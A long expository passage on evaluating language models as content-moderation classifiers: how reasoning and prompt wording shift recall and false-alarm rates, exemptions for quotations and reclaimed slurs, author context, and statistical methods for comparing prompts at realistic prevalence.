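At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model had a recall of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. If 1% of items were unsafe, about 95% of its flags would be wrong. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until false alarms fell to 1%, recall dropped to 13.8%. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop, because any model loses recall when its threshold rises. The fairer measure of reasoning's effect is the gap between 13.8% and the 40.0% recall that the same model reached without reasoning at the same false-alarm rate.

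When an untuned Llama-3-8B answered directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged only 63 other safe items. Yet its average accuracy on safety detection fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it presumably missed more unsafe items. In this case, reasoning made the model less likely to flag content, the opposite of the repair request's effect in code review.

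Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the other four untuned standard models on safety detection by 0.3 to 11.3 points. But when the researchers set thresholds that held false alarms to 15%, none of the five models caught more unsafe items with reasoning than without it. A better ability to tell safe items from unsafe ones therefore can't explain most of the gain in accuracy. More likely, reasoning shifted the scores so that the default threshold of 0.5 worked better. A developer could have gotten a similar benefit by adjusting the threshold for answers given without reasoning.

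### Why recall collapses under a strict limit

A strict limit on false alarms works only if the model gives its wrong flags lower scores than its correct ones. After the trained model reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many of its wrong verdicts had scores as extreme as its correct ones. Raising the threshold therefore removed correct flags along with wrong ones.

Among flagged items, the scores could no longer distinguish correct flags from false alarms very well. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 15.3% to 1% requires a threshold that removes more than nine in ten false alarms. If the scores contained no information, the threshold would remove the same share of correct flags, and recall would fall from 76.9% to about 5% (76.9% × 1/15.3). The actual recall was 13.8%, which is not much better. On HarmBench, recall fell from 89.0% at the default threshold to zero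 at the 1% limit.

Chegini and colleagues traced the extreme scores to the reasoning by interrupting it after each token and measuring the probability that the model would answer "Unsafe" at that point. For one harmless request, this probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%, for several models and on both tasks.

The curves show that when the reasoning goes wrong, the score rarely stops at 0.6 or 0.7. Liu and colleagues saw similar bunching near 0 and 1 after a model had written out its reasoning. The curves don't show that reasoning makes harmless items in general look more harmful, because they average only the harmless items that the model ended up flagging. Those items must finish above 0.5 by definition, so some upward movement is guaranteed. The scores of the 705 corrected false alarms fell.

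Two recent papers found the same pattern in models built for moderation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose scores are "almost perfectly polarized", which leaves no useful range for adjusting the threshold. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small classifier that outputs only a label kept far more recall than a reasoning model under a strict limit on false alarms.

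Reasoning can also raise recall. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-alarm rate at the default threshold was only 2.4%, so meeting the limit meant removing few false alarms. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. On safety detection, the average did about as well as direct answers and sometimes slightly worse.

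Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 worked less well than using token probabilities. With direct answers from QwQ-32B, average recall on safety detection at the 1% limit was 30.6% with token probabilities and 10.0% with the model's ratings. Models tend to output the same few numbers, which leaves too few distinct values to set a precise threshold. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain was more useful when it reasoned. On ToxicChat, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers remained better overall.

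### Leading the model through a policy's questions

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, in which Patel, Mehta and Blackburn tested eight open models on 11,315 posts from Twitter, 17% of them antisemitic. Every prompt let the model write freely before giving a label. The researchers' own method, Guided-CoT (for "chain of thought"), also told it what to consider, in five steps:

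- Break the post into parts to understand how it is written.
- Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
- Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
- Compare the post with the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) and its examples.
- Use these answers to judge the author's stance towards Jews.

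The main comparison used six of the eight models, leaving out both versions of Gemma 3 because they had flagged posts too readily in earlier tests. Each model judged each post 30 times, and its majority verdict counted. Guided-CoT raised F1 for all six models by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with the same policy and the plain instruction "Let's think step by step". Llama 3.1 70B reached the highest F1, rising from 0.57 to 0.66.

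The longer policy was less reliable without the guided steps. Adding the IHRA's examples to its short definition improved most models when each gave a single verdict, but lowered F1 for Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. Compared with the short definition alone, the plain step-by-step instruction didn't help those two models or Llama 70B.

Separate precision and recall figures are available for an earlier version of the dataset. On that version, Llama 70B with Guided-CoT had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.78, while a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained for the task had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.80. The guided model thus wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless posts, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5, and missed slightly more antisemitic ones. That is a respectable balance between the two errors for a model without special training, but the comparison doesn't show which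 kind of error the guided steps reduced.

Removing one step at a time suggests that the steps on sarcasm and quotation, on promotion versus awareness, and on the author's stance contributed most. All three can give the model a reason to clear a post that contains alarming words, which should reduce false alarms, but they can also expose veiled hostility. The step that told the model to follow the IHRA definition seemed to lower F1 for most models. The prompt already contained the policy, so this step repeated an instruction without adding a question.

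Guided questions also don't ensure that the model's verdict follows from its answers. A harmless post about a television award contained a typing error that turned "likes" into a slur for Jews. Llama 70B wrote that the post did not seem to promote antisemitism and did not directly target Jews, but flagged the post because of the slur.

Some of the reported benefit may not carry over to other settings. Patel and colleagues designed and evaluated the steps on the same dataset, with a single policy, so the prompt may fit these posts unusually well. Guided-CoT also produced much longer answers than the other prompts, and the researchers did not test equally long answers without the guidance.

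### When a demand for reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when the model has to work something out before it can answer. In the hallucination tests by Chegini and colleagues, it raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, which requires reasoning over the facts in a passage, and from 60.2% to 89.5% on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. On safety detection, the same model's average accuracy barely changed, at 80.6% with reasoning and 80.4% without. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* suggests two explanations for results like this. Current safety tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or moderation may be a simple labelling decision that seldom needs it. A model probably needs some analysis to judge a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, but not to judge an explicit threat.

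The kind of analysis a prompt requests also matters, and a long, analytical prompt doesn't have to make a model find more fault. Jin and Chen's 2025 study also tested a prompt that asked the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and then compare the two, without asking for a repair. GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of HumanEval's correct programs with this prompt, compared with 52.4% for the bare question. A related prompt, which worked like a checklist of obligations, reached 72.0% on HumanEval but reduced GPT-4o's score on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%. Since all the programs were correct, a model that approved everything would have scored 100%, so the gains could come entirely from GPT-4o becoming less willing to report faults. Like Guided-CoT, the comparison prompt put the analysis before the verdict and allowed either answer.

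Neither feature solves the problem of polarised scores. A developer who needs very few false alarms can take the score from a direct answer and reserve the slower analysis for doubtful items. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested the direct-answer step with a model that judges text and images and outputs only a label. When the half of cases with the least confident answers were set aside, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This result does not show whether reasoning would do better on the cases set aside. To find out, a developer would have to compare the prompts on those cases at the same false-alarm rate.

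## Instructions and context that reduce false alarms

Text added to a policy prompt can also describe what is harmless. Scope notes and exceptions reduced flagging on Bluesky, and extra rules on r/askscience were associated with fewer false alarms, so the effect of added text depends on its content as well as its length.

A developer can add text that widens the definition of harm, for instance by listing slurs and implied insults, or text that excludes cases such as quotation. Another option is to add facts about the item, such as who posted it, without changing the rules.

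### One policy written three ways

Suppose a local newspaper posts this, with the slur printed in full: "A councillor called a bus driver a [slur] on Tuesday, police said. The council has suspended him." The platform's policy prompt is only "Flag hate speech", and the developer considers three additions.

| Addition | Text | Likely effect on the news report |
|---|---|---|
| Wider description of harm | "Hate speech includes slurs, insults and demeaning stereotypes about race, religion, sex or sexual orientation, whether open or implied." | A false alarm becomes more likely, because the post contains a slur. |
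| Limit | "Do not flag posts that quote or report hateful language without endorsing it." | A false alarm becomes less likely, if the model recognises the quotation. |
| Fact about the item | "This account belongs to a local newspaper." | A false alarm becomes less likely, if the model connects the fact with the rule. |

A model that relies on surface words can match them to the wider description. Under the limit, the model still has to distinguish the councillor's use of the slur from the newspaper's report of it. The fact about the account helps only if the speaker's purpose matters under the policy, so it makes no difference if the platform bans every appearance of the slur.

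Limits can also cause misses. A user could write "as my neighbour always says" in front of a slur, and a model that takes those words at face value would let the post through.

Ideally, a limit makes a model less likely to flag quotations but no less likely to flag direct insults, which raises discriminability (d′). But the model may treat the limit as a general request for leniency and flag fewer posts of both kinds, which shifts only the criterion. False alarms fall in both cases, so a test on harmless posts alone can't show which change occurred.

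### Describing the harmless side

*ELPO* (2025), a method that improves prompts automatically, started with the question "Is the following text hate speech?" and produced a much longer prompt that includes both a limit and a default. The limit tells the model to distinguish hate speech from insults and criticism that don't target a protected group. The default tells it to answer "No" when the evidence is ambiguous. The limit could help the model separate the two, while the default mainly makes it flag less text.

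In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025) added definitions to the prompt one at a time. They tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on posts in Bengali, English, German and Hindi, after translating the non-English posts into English. A definition of hate speech raised the average weighted F1 only from about 35 to 36, and adding a definition of non-hate speech raised it another seven points.

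Most of that gain came from English, where the score rose from 34.0 to 52.6. The Bengali and Hindi scores rose by about five points each, and the German score by less than one. All of these scores are poor, since a model that gives the same answer every time would score about 33 on a balanced set. Llama 2 also often declined to answer. The researchers' program took the first keyword in each reply as the verdict, so a refusal that mentioned hate speech may have counted as a flag. The second definition may have helped partly by making the model refuse less often.

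In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) told their models to treat quotations as non-hateful and gave them instructions on reclaimed words. They report that these and other refinements improved performance, but they did not compare prompts with and without the refinements. Their claim is an informal observation, made after reading many of their system's errors.

They did measure the effect of another kind of context, the meanings of words. Their system runs two checks and flags a post if either finds hate speech. One check asks the model whether the post attacks people because of their identity. The other looks for listed slurs and shows the model a description of each word's offensive and harmless meanings. The Greek word for "sister", for example, can also mean "nun" or serve as a slur against gay men.

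On English tweets, Claude Sonnet 3.7's recall rose from 0.76 with the identity check alone to 0.89 with both checks, while its precision fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. A second reason for flagging would normally add more false alarms, and the harmless meanings may have helped to prevent them. A smaller Llama-based model gained less, with recall rising from 0.78 to 0.82 and precision falling from 0.87 to 0.82.

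Beno (2026) studied a neighbouring field in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* and found that explicit rule boundaries raised detection and cut false alarms for most of the models that check coding agents' actions.

#### A checklist with a question about endorsement

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) ask the model ten narrow questions about each post, in separate calls, instead of asking whether the post is hate speech. The questions include whether it contains a slur, dehumanises a group or threatens harm. Each question comes with a short rationale and examples of both "yes" and "no" answers. A decision tree, a series of yes/no branches learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

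The ninth question is whether the speaker is "endorsing the hateful message, rather than quoting, reporting, or joking". One example is a sentence explaining that a certain word is a derogatory term for a group. The correct answers are "yes" to the question about slurs and "no" to the one about endorsement. The newspaper's post should get the same answers, so the tree can clear it without ignoring slurs in other posts.

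Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with a bare question on eight models and five datasets. The area under the ROC curve, which a model can't raise merely by flagging less, increased in 37 of the 40 combinations. For Gemma 3 27B it rose from 0.605 to 0.802 on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, and from 0.868 to 0.925 on HateCheck.

The comparison still favours the checklist in two ways. The decision tree had learned from labelled posts in other datasets, while the bare question used none. The researchers also took the bare question's score after the model had written a justification, which can make the score less informative.

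The gain also came from the whole checklist, most of which describes harms. The endorsement question was among the five that did most to divide the posts in the learned decision trees, which suggests that it contributed, but Girón and colleagues did not test the checklist without it to measure how much.

Their error analysis shows how such a question could lead to a missed case. One post was a song lyric with slurs and a reference to killing. Mistral 24B classified the speaker as quoting rather than endorsing the words, and the tree narrowly cleared the post, which the dataset's annotators had labelled hateful. Girón and colleagues think the annotators overlooked the context, but on a platform that bans slurs in lyrics, clearing the post would be a miss.

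### Where the exclusions go

The order of the rules may matter too. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) compares a policy to a stack of sieves, in which a post that fits one category never reaches the next. Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti, who had led civic integrity at Meta, advise putting the most common category first, which usually means describing allowed content before prohibited content. They would move a category up if missing it would be especially harmful. Within each category, they list what it excludes before what it includes.

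Their sample hate speech policy follows this order. The model first checks whether the text is non-hateful, which requires any mention of a protected group to be neutral or positive. The newspaper's post may fail this check because it quotes a slur. It would then fall under "contextualized hate", a category for hateful language inside a passage that is not hateful as a whole. This is the mildest of three hate categories, and the platform has to allow it explicitly. If the platform removes everything in all three, the news report becomes a false alarm even though the model classified it correctly.

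Willner and Chakrabarti base their advice on their own trials and experience, and give no figures. Prome and colleagues provide a little evidence for it. When they reversed the order of their two definitions, presumably putting non-hate first, average F1 rose by another three points, with gains in three languages and a slight fall in English. Their model strongly favoured the "hate speech" label, so the new order may only have reduced that bias. The shuffled-rule test by Li and colleagues supports the broader point that order affects verdicts, but it doesn't support any particular order.

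Willner and Chakrabarti concede that policies with carefully defined limits are also hard to maintain. Even their short sample policy lists one exclusion under the heading for inclusions.

### An exemption for reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, out of pride or affection. The same word can be an attack in one post and a greeting in another, so a policy that bans slurs needs a limit that protects reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether adding such a limit to the prompt works in *Policy Over Purpose*.

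They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the slur against gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses. Four of the eight systems were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and the other four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard). Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, was a baseline.

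Agreement with the annotators was low. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 overall, and almost all scored below zero on the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. It was designed for requests to chatbots, so this task differed from its intended use.

#### Adding definitions

Chance and Chang compared a short prompt with a longer one on every system except ShieldGemma, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 have only one set of results because their output does not vary with the prompt. In the short prompt, the researchers asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory and in which of eight contexts it appeared, such as quotation or sarcasm. The longer prompt included definitions of all these terms.

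F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, both with the longer prompt.

The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the post's author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the short prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this information about the author rather than from the definitions.

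The models' explanations borrowed wording from the definitions. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became leading terms in explanations for calling a post reclaimed, and "reclamatory" became one of the two most characteristic terms in explanations for calling a post derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their verdicts more than how they reached them. Word counts are only indirect evidence for this, since a model that repeats a definition may also be applying it.

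Naming the context was harder for the models than telling reclaimed use from derogatory use. With the longer prompt, accuracy rose from 25% to 41% for Gemma 2 and from 35% to 40% for GPT-4o, but fell from 28% to 5% for WildChat, which used only three of the eight labels. A model that often fails to recognise quotations will also have trouble applying an exemption for them.

#### Whether the exemption improved discrimination

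ShieldGemma, a Google model, takes a written policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. Chance and Chang amended its hate speech policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

This F1 score treats "reclaimed" as the positive class, so a system scores higher when it lets reclaimed posts through. A system that flagged nothing would score about 0.74. The higher F1 therefore shows fewer false alarms, but not a better ability to tell the two uses apart.

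Chance and Chang say that the exemption lowered scores across the board and did not improve the ability to separate reclaimed posts from the others. But the average score fell twice as far for reclaimed posts as for the others, and the gap between the two averages widened by 0.07, which on its face looks like better separation.

The exemption can lower scores more for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones without helping the model tell them apart, because the same change in odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose a typical reclaimed post starts at 0.60 and a typical derogatory one at 0.90, and the exemption divides the odds of a violation by 1.7 for every post. The scores fall by 0.13 to 0.47 and by 0.06 to 0.84. The ranking of the posts stays the same, so the model separates the two kinds no better than before. The starting scores are invented, but the example shows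 that a uniform change in the odds could produce the published averages.

The results for individual slurs are less uniform:

| Average drop in violation score | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| N-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| B-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| F-word (calculated) | about 0.22 | about 0 |

The last row assumes that each type of post was spread evenly over the three slurs, which may be only roughly true. On the n-word, the exemption lowered both scores almost equally, and on the b-word it lowered the wrong score more. These two rows support Chance and Chang's reading. But if the even split is about right, the exemption was selective on the f-word. An uneven mix of slurs could also explain part of the overall gap.

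The published averages therefore don't show whether discrimination between violating and acceptable content improved. Comparing the areas under the ROC curve before and after the change would show this. Chance and Chang could calculate both areas from ShieldGemma's scores, but they don't report them.

Even with the exemption, ShieldGemma was poor at distinguishing derogatory posts from reclaimed ones. Its accuracy did not exceed 59%, which, with an F1 of 0.64, means that at best it flagged about 55% of derogatory posts and 38% of reclaimed ones (a d′ of about 0.4). The exemption also moved the scores of some derogatory posts closer to the 0.5 threshold or below it, so a platform that adopted it would probably miss more real abuse.

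### Information about who is speaking

Chance and Chang argue that readers need to know a speaker's relationship to the community to interpret a reclaimed slur, and that the text of a post often lacks this information. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), an earlier study that supplied their posts, supports this in some cases. When the n-word appeared in a quotation, annotators relied much more on the author's group membership to decide whether to report the post.

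Liartis and colleagues are more optimistic about text alone, arguing that tone, target and phrasing are often enough to separate reclaimed from derogatory use. The annotations in Chance and Chang's study give this view some support. The annotators assumed that every post came from a member of the community but still judged about 41% of the posts derogatory, so they must have relied on cues other than membership.

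In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) tested the effect of adding the author's name and username to the text of a post. They gave 15 open models 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram, with and without this information, along with a long codebook that already contained examples of what each category of antisemitism includes and excludes. They expected names to help with posts from sources like the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly that often reports on antisemitic incidents but is very unlikely to express antisemitism.

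| Model | Recall, text only | Recall, with author | False-alarm rate, text only (calculated) | False-alarm rate, with author (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 87% | about 23% | about 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 64% | 67% | about 17% | about 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78% | 86% | about 14% | about 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 52% | about 40% | about 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 80% | about 7% | about 7% |
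| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77% | 76% | about 7% | about 9% |

The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that about 37% of the test posts were antisemitic. Wiedemann and Wehrend conclude that author information raised precision and recall for most of the older models. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 14B both caught more antisemitic posts and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, which a shift of the criterion alone can't produce. Llama 3.1 8B flagged fewer posts of both kinds, and its d′ fell slightly.

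Author information helps less than Wiedemann and Wehrend imply when they write in their abstract that it "drastically reduces false positives". Llama 3.3's false-alarm rate fell by about a sixth, while Qwen 3 32B improved mainly by missing fewer cases. The newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, did not benefit. Wiedemann and Wehrend suggest that these models can already recognise neutral reporting or criticism from the text.

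In principle, the author's name has an advantage over the exemption in ShieldGemma's policy because the name differs from post to post. The exemption is the same text for every item, so the model has to determine where it applies. A name can make the model less likely to flag a newspaper's post and more likely to flag one from a channel known for conspiracy theories, which would explain why recall rose along with precision.

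Naming the source can also mislead the model. In the full collection of about 126,000 posts, the model that Wiedemann and Wehrend chose labelled 15.9% of Telegram posts antisemitic but 1.7% of Facebook posts. A name that reveals the kind of source is therefore evidence of how likely a violation is, whatever the post says. A model that relies on this evidence will do better on average, but it will wrongly flag harmless posts from suspect channels and miss abuse from respectable accounts. Wiedemann and Wehrend did not swap names between posts, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from a better reading of the text and how much from the reputation of the source.

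## Testing a prompt under the conditions of use

Many published comparisons of prompts report only F1 or include only violating or only non-violating items, so they can't show whether a new prompt is better or only flags more. A developer can find out by testing both prompts on a few thousand labelled posts from the platform's own traffic.

### Running both prompts on the same posts

The developer keeps the posts, the model version and its settings fixed, runs the old and new prompts on every post, and looks at the verdicts that changed. Suppose the short and detailed prompts from the worked example at the start, with 100 violating and 9,900 harmless posts, differ as follows:

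| | Newly flagged by the detailed prompt | Newly cleared by the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 21 (right) | 3 (wrong) |
| Harmless posts | 160 (wrong) | 12 (right) |

The prompts produce different labels for 196 posts, and the detailed prompt's label is correct for 33 of them. One person can read all 196 and look for what the 160 new false alarms have in common, which a change in F1 can't show.

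McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in both directions were equally likely. The developer should apply it to violating and harmless posts separately, because applying it to all the posts together tests only for a change in overall accuracy. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical scanners, uses the exact version of the test when fewer than 25 items change. For the 24 violating posts whose classification changed here, the probability is about 0.0003, so the gain in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

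Some verdicts also change between runs of the same prompt, so it helps to run the old prompt twice and count those changes too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found almost no such variation in open models set to always pick the top-scoring token. Other settings can be less stable.

Running both prompts on the same posts also reduces the number of posts needed. If b and c are the shares of posts that change in each direction, the number required for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

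N = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose a new prompt raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1.0% by newly flagging 0.6% of harmless posts and clearing 0.1%. Detecting this change takes about 2,200 harmless posts if both prompts are tested on the same posts, but about 4,700 per prompt if each is tested on a separate sample. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction on a public leaderboard of language models, where the paired formula lowered the number of items required by a median factor of 2.15. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 model comparisons had too few items to meet this standard.

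### How many harmless posts are enough

Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes more posts than many developers expect, because the uncertainty of the estimate depends on the number of false alarms in the sample. The table assumes that the true rate and the rate observed in the sample are both 0.5%. The last column gives the range of precision that each interval implies at 1% prevalence and 60% recall.

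| Harmless posts tested | False alarms found | 95% interval for the rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 18% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2% to 1.2% | 34% to 74% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.34% to 0.74% | 45% to 64% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.41% to 0.61% | 50% to 60% |

These are Wilson intervals, which stay reliable for small proportions. With 200 posts, the developer can't tell whether most flags will be right or wrong. About 5,000 posts is a reasonable minimum, since the interval then clearly excludes a rate of 1%. A smaller sample can still support an upper limit. If a prompt flags none of 600 harmless posts, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.5%.

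Public benchmarks are usually too small to measure low false-alarm rates precisely. *Safety-Flag* combines seven of them, with about 100 harmless items from each. That is enough to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items, from OLMo-2-7B, which flagged 10%. But a model with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would flag only three or four of the roughly 700 harmless items.

### Reweighting results to the real prevalence

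At 1% prevalence, a random sample with 5,000 harmless posts contains only about 50 violating ones. A recall estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Developers therefore add more violating posts, but F1 on the enlarged set no longer reflects performance on real traffic.

In the worked example, the prompt that flagged more had the higher F1 on a balanced set. On such a set, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds as many wrong flags as raising recall by one point adds correct ones, but at 1% prevalence it adds 99 times as many.

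In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts for detecting adult content on a balanced set labelled by experts. One prompt aimed for few false alarms and the other for a balance between false alarms and missed cases. With GPT-5, the balanced prompt's recall was 23.8 points higher, its false-alarm rate 17.0 points higher and its F1 9.9 points higher. If those differences held for 10,000 posts of which 1% were violations, the balanced prompt would catch about 24 more violations and wrongly flag about 1,700 more harmless posts. The real number of wrongly flagged posts would probably be lower, because Pinterest deliberately fills the set with difficult cases.

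The simplest correction is to measure recall on the violating posts and the false-alarm rate on the harmless ones, then calculate precision with the formula given earlier. Counting each harmless post in a balanced set 99 times gives the same result for 1% prevalence. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) has figures showing that this works when only the proportions differ. Llama-3 had a precision of 76.4% and an F1 of 85.9 on a balanced version of a toxic-comment dataset. The formula uses its recall and precision there to predict a precision of about 28% on the original set, where 10.8% of comments are toxic. The measured precision was 28.4%, and F1 was 44.0.

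If the developer doesn't know the prevalence, the model's own flags can supply an estimate. With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and q for the share of traffic that the model flags,

prevalence = (q − f) / (r − f)

The detailed prompt in the worked example flags 2.76% of posts, so the estimated prevalence of violations is (2.76 − 2) / (78 − 2), or 1%. When violations are rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can change this estimate substantially. If the developer had measured that rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to about 0.3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this correction when false alarms are no longer negligible compared with the measured prevalence.

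#### Importance-weighted sampling

A developer can also choose the most informative harmless items and correct for the choice afterwards. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) did this for money-laundering detection. The smaller of its two test sets has 1,015,669 simulated bank transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit, and testing a model on all of them would take about a million prompts. The researchers kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 legitimate ones. These include all 363 legitimate transactions that simpler classifiers had scored as most suspicious and a random selection from the rest.

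Each transaction is then given a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. The illicit and suspicious transactions have a weight of 1, and the other legitimate ones have an average weight of about 474. Adding up the weights separately for hits, misses and false alarms estimates how many of each the model would have produced on the full set.

The weights lower the F1 score for flagging every transaction from 50% on the selected set to 0.246%. They can also change which prompt scores higher. For Qwen3.5-27B, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered unweighted F1 from 45.8% to 40.7% but raised weighted F1 from 0.230% to 0.240%. Neither prompt was useful, since flagging every transaction would have scored slightly higher. The prompts also never marked which transaction the model should judge, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models could do this task.

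In moderation, nobody has a complete list of violating posts, so the developer has to sample those as well. Suppose a simple classifier ranks 100,000 posts by how likely they are to be violations. The developer has experts label the 2,000 highest-ranked posts and a random 2,000 of the other 98,000. The experts find 700 violations in the first group and 6 in the second. Each post in the second group counts 49 times, because the 2,000 sampled posts represent 98,000.

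| | Suspicious posts (weight 1) | Other posts (weight 49) | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 560 of 700 | 2 of 6 | 80% | 66% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 260 of 1,300 | 5 of 1,994 | 8.0% | 0.5% |

Without weights, the prompt seems to catch more violations than it does and to raise about sixteen times as many false alarms as it does. The weighted rates are much closer to the truth but uncertain, because five posts account for nearly half of the estimated false alarms. Nitarach and colleagues faced the same problem. In a check with conventional classifiers, their F1 estimates were typically within about three points of the true value, but the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide.

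Reweighting can't correct for a test set whose harmless posts differ from those in the traffic. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets, of which 0.7% on average were hateful. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets. The rarity of hateful tweets explains part of the drop. But offensive tweets that weren't hateful were also far more common than hateful ones, and the detectors often gave them the highest scores. A developer who collects harmless posts from polite conversations would miss these false alarms.

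### Comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate

In the worked example, the detailed prompt has a recall of 78% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the short prompt has a recall of 60% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. To tell whether the detailed prompt is better at separating violating posts from acceptable ones, the developer needs a score for each post, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

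A developer with 5,000 harmless posts can sort them by their score under the detailed prompt and set the threshold at the 25th highest score, so that 0.5% of them reach it. Recall is then the share of violating posts that score at or above the threshold. The developer sets a separate threshold for the short prompt in the same way. If both prompts then catch 60% of violations, the added detail only made the model more likely to flag posts. If the detailed prompt catches 68% and the short one 60%, the detailed prompt separates violating posts from harmless ones better at that false-alarm rate.

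The prompt that misses fewer cases at a 5% false-alarm rate may miss more at 0.5%, so the developer should compare the prompts at false-alarm rates the platform could accept. It's also safer to set the thresholds on half of the posts and measure missed cases and false alarms on the rest, since a threshold that depends on 25 posts partly reflects chance.

The developer can instead match the share of all posts that each prompt flags. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares seven toxicity classifiers both at their usual thresholds and at thresholds that make each flag as many comments as the reference labels do. When two prompts flag the same number of posts from the same set, the one that catches more violations also raises fewer false alarms. Setting thresholds to match the prompts' flag rates requires no labels, so the developer needs labels only to count the violations among the flagged posts.

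#### When the model returns only yes or no

Some companies don't let developers see token probabilities. Hu could get them for GPT-4.1 mini but not for GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model. Without them, a developer can still choose between two prompts from the verdicts alone if one has both higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the developer can add a stricter or more lenient sentence to each prompt and compare the resulting recall and false-alarm rates. For example, a short prompt with "flag borderline cases" added might match the detailed prompt's recall with fewer false alarms.

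An alternative is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer and convert that into a probability that the post is a violation. A "no" with 95% confidence, for example, becomes a 5% chance of a violation. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found that converted confidence often ranked items well on reading-comprehension and medical questions. But it took few distinct values, as in the tests by Chegini and colleagues, which left only 1 to 13 levels at which to set a threshold.

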